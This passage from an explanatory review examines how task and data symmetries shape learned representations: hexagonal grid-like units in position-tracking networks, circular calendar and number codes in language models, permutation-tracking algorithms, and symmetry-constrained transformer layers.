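3. **Hexagons.** Requiring activity to be non-negative breaks the tie. The pattern h has high peaks and shallow troughs, since it ranges from 3 down to −1.5, while two waves at right angles range from 2 to −2. In the theory, the constraint acts through the average cube of the response, which is 1.5 for h and 0 for the square pattern. Only triplets of waves whose wave vectors sum to zero contribute to this average, and triplets of equal frequency must then form an equilateral triangle.

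The experiments in the 2019 paper agreed with these steps. With broad Gaussian outputs (simple bumps without inhibition), networks learned square lattices, because the slowest waves that fit in a square box run parallel to its walls. Centre-surround outputs gave irregular patterns, and adding the non-negativity constraint made them hexagonal.

The results were similar for three architectures, one of which received place-cell activity as input and no velocities. The theory therefore explains how a network might encode position, whether or not it tracks movement.

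### The challenge

For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on the task, varying the architecture, the training method and the encoding of position in the outputs. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent learned to track position, but only about 10 per cent of those had grid-like units. This count was generous, because a network qualified if a single unit had a grid score above 0.8.

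The 10 per cent is not a natural frequency, since it depends on the mix of settings. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised the figure. The comparison between output encodings is more informative:

| Output encoding | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates, or a distance and an angle | None |
| Gaussian bumps | None beyond the level of smoothed noise |
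| Difference of Gaussians | Very rare, even at settings where the theory allows them |
| Difference of softmaxes, with one width | Common at well-chosen widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with varied widths and several bumps per unit | None |

Both "difference" encodings subtract a wide bump from a narrow one to create a centre-surround response. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but those papers' code used softmaxes, which scale each bump to sum to 1 across the output units.

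A short calculation shows why this matters. If the two bumps have equal totals and widths σ and 2σ, the strength of a wave with frequency k in the outputs is proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²).

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, which gives the ring the theory requires. If the bumps have equal heights instead, the wide one dominates at low frequencies, so the strongest "wave" is a constant and there is no ring.

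The same formula determines the spacing. The best wavelength is about 6.5σ, so the hexagonal lattice has a spacing of about 7.5σ, or 91 cm for a width σ of 12 cm. In the trained networks, the spacing also increased with the width the researchers chose. Nearly every network had only one spacing, whereas animals have several.

The networks with varied outputs show that the task did not require these choices. Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes and often fire in several places. Networks trained to produce such outputs tracked position just as well, but without grid-like units.

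### The reply and what remains disputed

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that these results were consistent with their theory, because hexagons emerge "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". In their 2023 paper, they describe non-negative activity and centre-surround outputs as essential. Both sides therefore accept that learning to track position is not enough to produce hexagons.

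They still disagree about how reliably hexagons appear when the theory's conditions hold. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, contest three points:

- **Width.** The reply reported that hexagons were robust for output widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that moving from 12 cm to either 11 or 13 cm eliminated them. They repeated their wider sweep, from 8 to 20 cm, with networks as large as those in the reply, and again found high sensitivity.
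- **Gaussian outputs.** The reply came with code that produced square lattices from Gaussian outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices disappeared when they reduced dropout or changed the learning rate or optimiser, although the networks still tracked position well.
- **Hexagons or squares.** Replacing tanh units with non-negative ReLU units raised the scores for hexagonal symmetry, as the theory predicts, but raised those for square symmetry even more. The same networks contained both kinds of lattice.

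The evidence supports the theory's negative predictions better than its positive ones. With differences of Gaussians, no lattices appeared outside the range of settings that the theory allows. Inside that range, only one run out of 1,086 did as well as the softmax networks, and two runs with the same settings but different random starts failed. The theory describes the best static encoding and leaves out the training process, which may explain some of these failures.

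Researchers also disagree about whether sensitivity to settings matters. Dorrell and Whittington never found it "as damning" as the critics did, since the brain could use the settings that work. They object more to the centre-surround outputs, which fit real place cells less well than Gaussians do.

### Deriving hexagons from explicit requirements

Another approach is to state what a good code for position should do and derive the pattern from that. One proposal is equal sensitivity, also called conformal isometry. It requires that short movements of equal length change the activations by the same amount, whatever the direction or starting position: ‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖ = s‖d‖ for small d, where g(x) is the vector of activations at position x and s is a constant.

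For very short movements, this requirement rules out stripes but not squares. Take a module that contains every shift of a pattern. Up to a constant factor, a movement d changes its activations by a squared distance of

Σ 2(1 − cos(kᵢ·d)),

where the sum runs over the pattern's waves. For small d, this is the same in every direction for both the square and the hexagonal pattern. Over longer distances, the patterns differ. With the square pattern, moving a quarter of a wavelength diagonally changes the activations about 5 per cent more than moving the same distance along one of the waves. With the hexagonal pattern, the largest difference between directions is about 0.1 per cent. The requirement therefore favours hexagons only if it also covers movements of some length, and that length sets the spacing.

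In *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), Xu and colleagues added this requirement to a recurrent network's training, and hexagonal patterns emerged. Their networks learned no lattices with Gaussian outputs alone.

A similar-sounding requirement can lead to a different lattice. In *On the optimality of grid cells*, Papadimitriou (2016) looked for the code that is most sensitive to small movements despite noise. In two dimensions, under additional assumptions, the best response is a product of two sinusoids. If the sinusoids vary along perpendicular directions, the lattice is square.

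More recent tests separate the effect of encoding position from that of tracking it. Dorrell and Whittington describe experiments by Pettersen and colleagues, who required a network to preserve distances, kept its activity non-negative, and penalized total activity. The network formed hexagonal patterns without path integration, but the lattices fell into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, a split not seen in real grid-cell modules. When the network also had to track movement, the lattices aligned.

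Tracking movement therefore does contribute something. If all the cells in a module have shifted copies of the same lattice, then the active cell and the movement together determine which cell should be active next, and the same rule works everywhere in the box.

However, the hexagonal units may not do the tracking. Pettersen and colleagues and another group found that standard recurrent networks could track position without their grid-like units. Units with striped responses, each close to a single plane wave, seemed to do the tracking. Chu and colleagues explain that these networks track movement separately along two directions, and that the requirement on the outputs then combines the stripes into hexagons. The part that tracks movement therefore resembles the irreps themselves, while the hexagons come from the encoding.

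### Which part of the result the symmetry explains

| Feature of the units | Where it comes from | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plane waves | Outputs that look the same from every position | Varied place cells give no lattice |
| Spacing | Width of the output bumps, or the distance over which sensitivity must be equal | Changing the width changes the spacing |
| Hexagons in the centre-surround networks | Non-negative activity | Irregular patterns |
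| Shared orientation | Tracking movement | Two groups, 30 degrees apart |

Symmetry accounts for only the first row, and the researchers built that symmetry into the outputs. The hexagons looked like a successful prediction because neuroscientists already knew about grid cells and could adjust a model until it matched them. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist not involved in the dispute, told the McGovern Institute that such "postdiction" is weaker evidence than a prediction, since a network with many adjustable settings can often reproduce a known result.

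The S5 networks are less open to this objection because their labels do not favour any irrep, whereas centre-surround outputs are concentrated on a ring of plane waves before training starts. Researchers can check for such a bias by applying the Fourier transform to the training targets as well as the trained weights. If the targets already contain the pattern, they can train more networks on the same task with differently encoded outputs and see whether the pattern still appears.

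## Language models: calendars, arithmetic and permutations

The question "What month is four months after March?" has a task symmetry, because starting one month later makes the answer one month later. The text a language model is trained on may have a different symmetry, in which how often two month names appear near each other depends only on how far apart the months are. Either symmetry could lead a model to arrange the months in a circle, so finding a circle does not show which one produced it.

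### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for structures like this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder needs many latents with similar decoder vectors to cover a circle, so they grouped similar vectors and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Twelve months can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million ways, not counting rotations and reflections, so the calendar order is very unlikely to be an accident.

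They then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, which suggests that the circles come from something other than learning to do this arithmetic.

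Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answers of the two models that could do the task. They fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the starting day, moved the activations to another day's position, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's whole activation vector. When they tried positions all over the plane in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The models therefore use the circle to identify the starting day, but these experiments do not show that they add days by rotating it.

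### Why the text predicts a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to the training text. Its proofs concern word embedding models, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let M be the matrix whose entry for words i and j measures how much more often they co-occur than chance would predict. An eigenvector of M is a vector that M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Earlier work showed that word embedding models learn the main eigenvectors of M. Each of these supplies one coordinate for every word, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

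Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so M(i, j) = C(i − j), with intervals counted modulo 12. Apply M to a wave that takes the value e^(2πikj/12) at month j. Writing m = i − j, the result at month i is

Σ C(i − j)e^(2πikj/12) = e^(2πiki/12) · Σ C(m)e^(−2πikm/12).

(In the exponent, the i in 2πi is the imaginary unit and the other i is the month.) The last sum does not depend on the month, so M only rescales the wave. An interval counts the same forwards and backwards, so frequencies k and −k have the same eigenvalue. We can therefore combine them into a cosine and a sine.

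The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose each season scores 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season.

| Pattern over spring, summer, autumn, winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 3 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it does not separate them. The next two patterns place the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), in order around a circle. The symmetry guarantees that the patterns are waves, but the slowest wave has the largest remaining eigenvalue only because neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. For months, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, which makes the wave with one cycle per year the strongest.

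The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, larger text-embedding models and the internal activations of language models. Historical years do not repeat, so the theory predicts that they form an open curve with ripples instead of a closed circle, and they did. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts when co-occurrence depends on distance.

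When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Much of the vocabulary therefore reflects the symmetry, which makes the circle hard to remove.

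"May" was an exception because it is also a verb, and it was left out of that reconstruction. In a language model, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. The theory for word embeddings does not cover this use of context, and the evidence for full language models is a close match with the predicted shapes rather than a proof.

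### Adding months without turning the circle

A model that added months by rotating the circle should handle every starting month equally well, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama-3.1-8B does not. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82 per cent of month questions, 92 per cent of weekday questions and 97 per cent of hour questions. Most errors came when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle. The model's outputs therefore break the task's symmetry even though it represents months on a circle.

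This pattern fits the paper's finding that the model adds in base 10 and converts the sum afterwards. The researchers tested this by patching, or copying part of the activations from one run of the model into another. When they copied the part that encodes the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. They also copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. The model never answered with a month, and in more than 60 per cent of cases it gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100.

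The same test showed where many of the model's mistakes occurred. Patching recovered the correct sum for 63 per cent of the month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Symmetry also helps explain the extra 100. The model encodes these sums with waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same phase in every wave, and only other information could distinguish them.

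These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day before the model combined it with the interval. Llama-3.1-8B combines the two at the last word of the prompt. The answer was present there after layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25. The model seems to use the calendar circle to represent the starting point before the calculation and the answer after it.

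### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

The symmetry of the week consists of shifts by whole days. A continuous circle would also imply that a point partway between Monday and Tuesday has a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, because "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activations towards the previous and next day, respectively. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reports that distances along a curve fitted through a model's activations match distances between its outputs.

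Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the weekdays form a continuous circle and concluded that they behave more like seven separate states. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, so the shifts may have little to do with time. When the prompt asked for an hour, moving the activations up to halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

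Gupta and colleagues could reproduce the smooth changes in output only by intervening close to the last layer. When they intervened at layer 2, the output changed little near each day's position and quickly in between. Part of this stepping comes from the weekday words among the model's possible outputs, but weaker stepping remained after they excluded those words. The result does not contradict the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which predicts the positions of the seven words but not whether the model uses the space between them.

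### A helix or a collection of heuristics

As with movement in open space, the shift symmetry of ordinary addition allows waves of any period. It also allows a straight line, on which adding a number means moving along by that amount. Something other than the symmetry must determine which of these a network uses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both a line and several waves in how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers. They describe the representation of a number a as a generalised helix built from nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The periods reflect decimal notation, since a number's last digit repeats every 10. Periods 2, 5 and 10 were clear in the data, but they chose 100 partly because our number system is decimal.

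To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum and replaced the activations for the first number with the helix's values for a different number. This raised the logit of the new answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the different number's real activations. Replacing the helix with the nine directions of greatest variation gave 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so flexible fitting alone doesn't explain the result. The helix did worse than the nine directions on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

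Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then add with the clock procedure that Nanda and colleagues proposed for small networks. In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for a and b to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices. The account of the small networks was also weakest on this step, and some of those networks turned out to use the pizza procedure instead.

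Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found that many individual neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180. Each of these neurons slightly raises the logits of suitable answers, and the correct answer gets the highest logit because many neurons raise it.

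In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance, and 91 per cent of those neurons fitted at least one of the patterns. Accuracy started at 95 per cent, and removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered it by an average of 29 points on problems that matched the pattern and by less on others. Removing the neurons that should matter for a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of unrelated neurons. However, the researchers defined the patterns by looking at the neurons, and some neurons did not fire on problems that matched their pattern.

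The heuristic and wave accounts of addition conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that fires when the first number is even implements a heuristic, and its activation also follows a wave of period 2. Neither paper's interventions rule out the other account. Heuristic neurons have to get the two numbers from some representation, which could be a helix, so replacing that representation would change the answer under either account. And if neurons add using waves, removing the ones that respond to a particular problem would also disrupt the model's answer to it.

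*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows how the heuristic and circular accounts of addition can be compatible. The paper identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, that respond periodically to the inputs. One, for example, fires when the starting hour is a multiple of five, which looks like a heuristic. Together, the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow on a circle, and the arrow's angle gives the sum modulo that period. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 per cent.

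Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of periodic calculation accounts for most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues think waves explain only part of it. A neuron that fires only for results between 150 and 180 cannot rely on the helix's four periods alone, because they all divide 100 and the neuron would also fire between 250 and 280. It would also need the helix's linear part or a longer period. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the helix study used sums of numbers below 100, while the heuristics study used all four operations with numbers up to 1,000. Even in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal to steer the answer, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

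*Convergent Evolution* (2026) investigates where the waves come from, using models trained only to add. When a model writes a large number in several pieces, it has to compute each piece as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular codes emerge. When each number is a single piece, the code depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. The modular symmetry in the first case comes from how the researchers encode numbers, much as the outputs of position-tracking networks determined whether hexagons appeared.

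*Close enough?* (2026) reviews further studies that found wave-like number codes in several families of models. In one study, mistakes in long additions tended to be off-by-one errors because noise affected the signal for carrying a digit. The interventions on the helix, the heuristics and the 28 neurons all used models released in 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to how the strongest models of 2026 add.

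### How language models track permutations

Researchers can control both the task and the training text when they study permutations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) trains GPT-2 and Pythia models to read a list of up to 100 permutations from S3 or S5 and report the combined result after each one. The S5 networks discussed earlier combine only two permutations, so they do not need a strategy for long lists.

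Group theory suggests two shortcuts for multiplying a list of permutations. Because multiplication is associative, a model can compute (ab)(cd) instead of working from left to right. If each layer combines neighbouring products in pairs, the number of permutations in each product doubles with every layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. The second shortcut uses parity. Whether the result is even or odd depends only on how many odd permutations the list contains, not on their order.

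Li and colleagues found that models learn one of two algorithms for composing a list of permutations. The associative algorithm combines increasingly long stretches of the list. The parity-associative algorithm works out the parity of the result in early layers and finds the rest of the answer by combining stretches. The researchers found no evidence that any model worked through the list one permutation at a time.

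| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Fails, or succeeds only at the final layer | Succeeds in earlier layers |
| Attention in early layers | No heads that pick out odd permutations | Some heads attend to odd permutations |
| Course of training | Parity and full answer improve together | Parity comes first |
| Lists that are too long | Parity and full answer fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer |

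The errors in the last row distinguish the algorithms without access to the weights. On lists of a certain length, a parity-associative model often gives the wrong permutation but with the right parity. Li and colleagues found a matching error inside these models by patching, in which they changed the first permutation in a list and then restored the original activations for part of the list. In the middle layers, this could recover everything about the original answer except its parity, as expected if the model has already computed parity separately.

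In parity-associative models trained on S3, the activations for the six possible answers formed a triangular prism. One direction separated even from odd permutations, and the other two grouped the answers into three pairs, each with one even and one odd permutation. These pairs are cosets of a subgroup that contains a single swap, as in the coset circuits for S5. But in S3, every way of pairing the even permutations with the odd ones gives the left or right cosets of such a subgroup, so the pairs are not independent evidence for coset tracking. The tests also identify the order in which a model combines permutations but not how it multiplies any two of them. Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm.

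The associative and parity-associative algorithms both fit the symmetry of the task, and small differences in training, sometimes only the order of the data, could change which one a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they had not. Models that used the associative algorithm learned faster and usually handled longer lists.

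Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by changing its earlier training, while keeping the task and its symmetry the same. A model trained first to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. Other models were trained first on artificial documents in which certain S3 permutations tended to appear together, as words on the same topic do. These documents contained nothing about how permutations combine, yet every model then learned the associative algorithm. Documents with permutations in random order had no such effect.

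Many of the operations that a language model has to track do not form a group. If a program sets a variable to 5, no later step can recover the old value from the new one, so the operation has no inverse. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) therefore describes state tracking with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. Associativity still holds, so a model could combine stretches of steps, but results that depend on inverses, such as cosets having equal size, no longer apply.

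### Imposing the symmetry on every layer

A transformer's weights can be hard to interpret even when its outputs respect a symmetry, because each layer may use its own arbitrary coordinates. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this arbitrariness by building the task's symmetry into every layer during training.

In the in-context classification task, the transformer receives 64 points, each with seven features and one of three class labels, and has to classify a new point. The classification rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the transformer must infer it from the examples. Reordering the seven features the same way in every point should leave the answer unchanged, and renaming the classes should rename the answer accordingly.

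Lutz and colleagues randomly shuffled the features and the labels before each attention layer and undid the shuffle afterwards. They drew a new shuffle for every layer on every pass. A fixed shuffle would have achieved nothing, because the weights could have adapted to it. Since the shuffle changed each time, the weights had to work for every shuffle.

Seven features and three labels give a 10-by-10 weight matrix with 100 entries. If shuffling the features or the labels doesn't change the matrix, all seven diagonal entries for features must be equal, and so must all the off-diagonal entries between features. The same is true for labels, and each of the two blocks that connect features with labels can contain only one repeated number. This leaves six free numbers, but just two per matrix described the trained weights well.

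With so few numbers, the researchers could write down what each layer does. Let X contain the features of the example points and Y their labels, measured relative to the average over classes. Each layer computes

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ),

then adds α′AX to X and γ′AY to Y. Here, α, γ, α′ and γ′ are the layer's four numbers, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Every point therefore moves towards a weighted average of the examples, with more weight on those that have similar features and labels. The new point starts without a label and picks one up from the examples it resembles. Many earlier papers had proposed that transformers learn from examples by imitating gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, but this rule moves the points themselves instead of adjusting a classifier.

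The rule also led to the correct prediction that unlabelled points would help, because they show where the clusters lie. In a version of the task with eight labelled points, adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised the transformer's accuracy from about 75 per cent to over 80. Transformers retrained on this task, and on versions with wrong labels or differently shaped classes, learned weights with the same structure.

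It is less certain that an ordinary transformer follows the same rule. When Lutz and colleagues gave modified and unmodified networks the same prompts, the networks' predictions agreed closely (R² above 0.98), but only after averaging over five training runs of each kind, which hides differences between individual networks. The two kinds of network also responded similarly to changes in the new point and relied on similar examples, with about as much agreement as between two unmodified networks. The extracted rule matched the unmodified network's outputs with an R² of about 0.9.

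All these comparisons test how outputs depend on inputs, which can be the same in networks with very different internals. An R² of 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since the clock formula fits pizza circuits fairly well even though it is the wrong formula for them. For a more direct test, researchers could look for a change of coordinates in each layer of the unmodified network that turns its activations into the rule's X and Y. They could then edit those activations and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

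The unmodified networks in this study were also much simpler than language models, with one attention head per layer, no feed-forward layers and only artificial training data. The method requires a symmetry that researchers can apply to the activations at every layer. They could shuffle the seven features in this task because the features were interchangeable by design, but nobody knows of a comparable set of interchangeable coordinates for the activations of a model trained on ordinary text.
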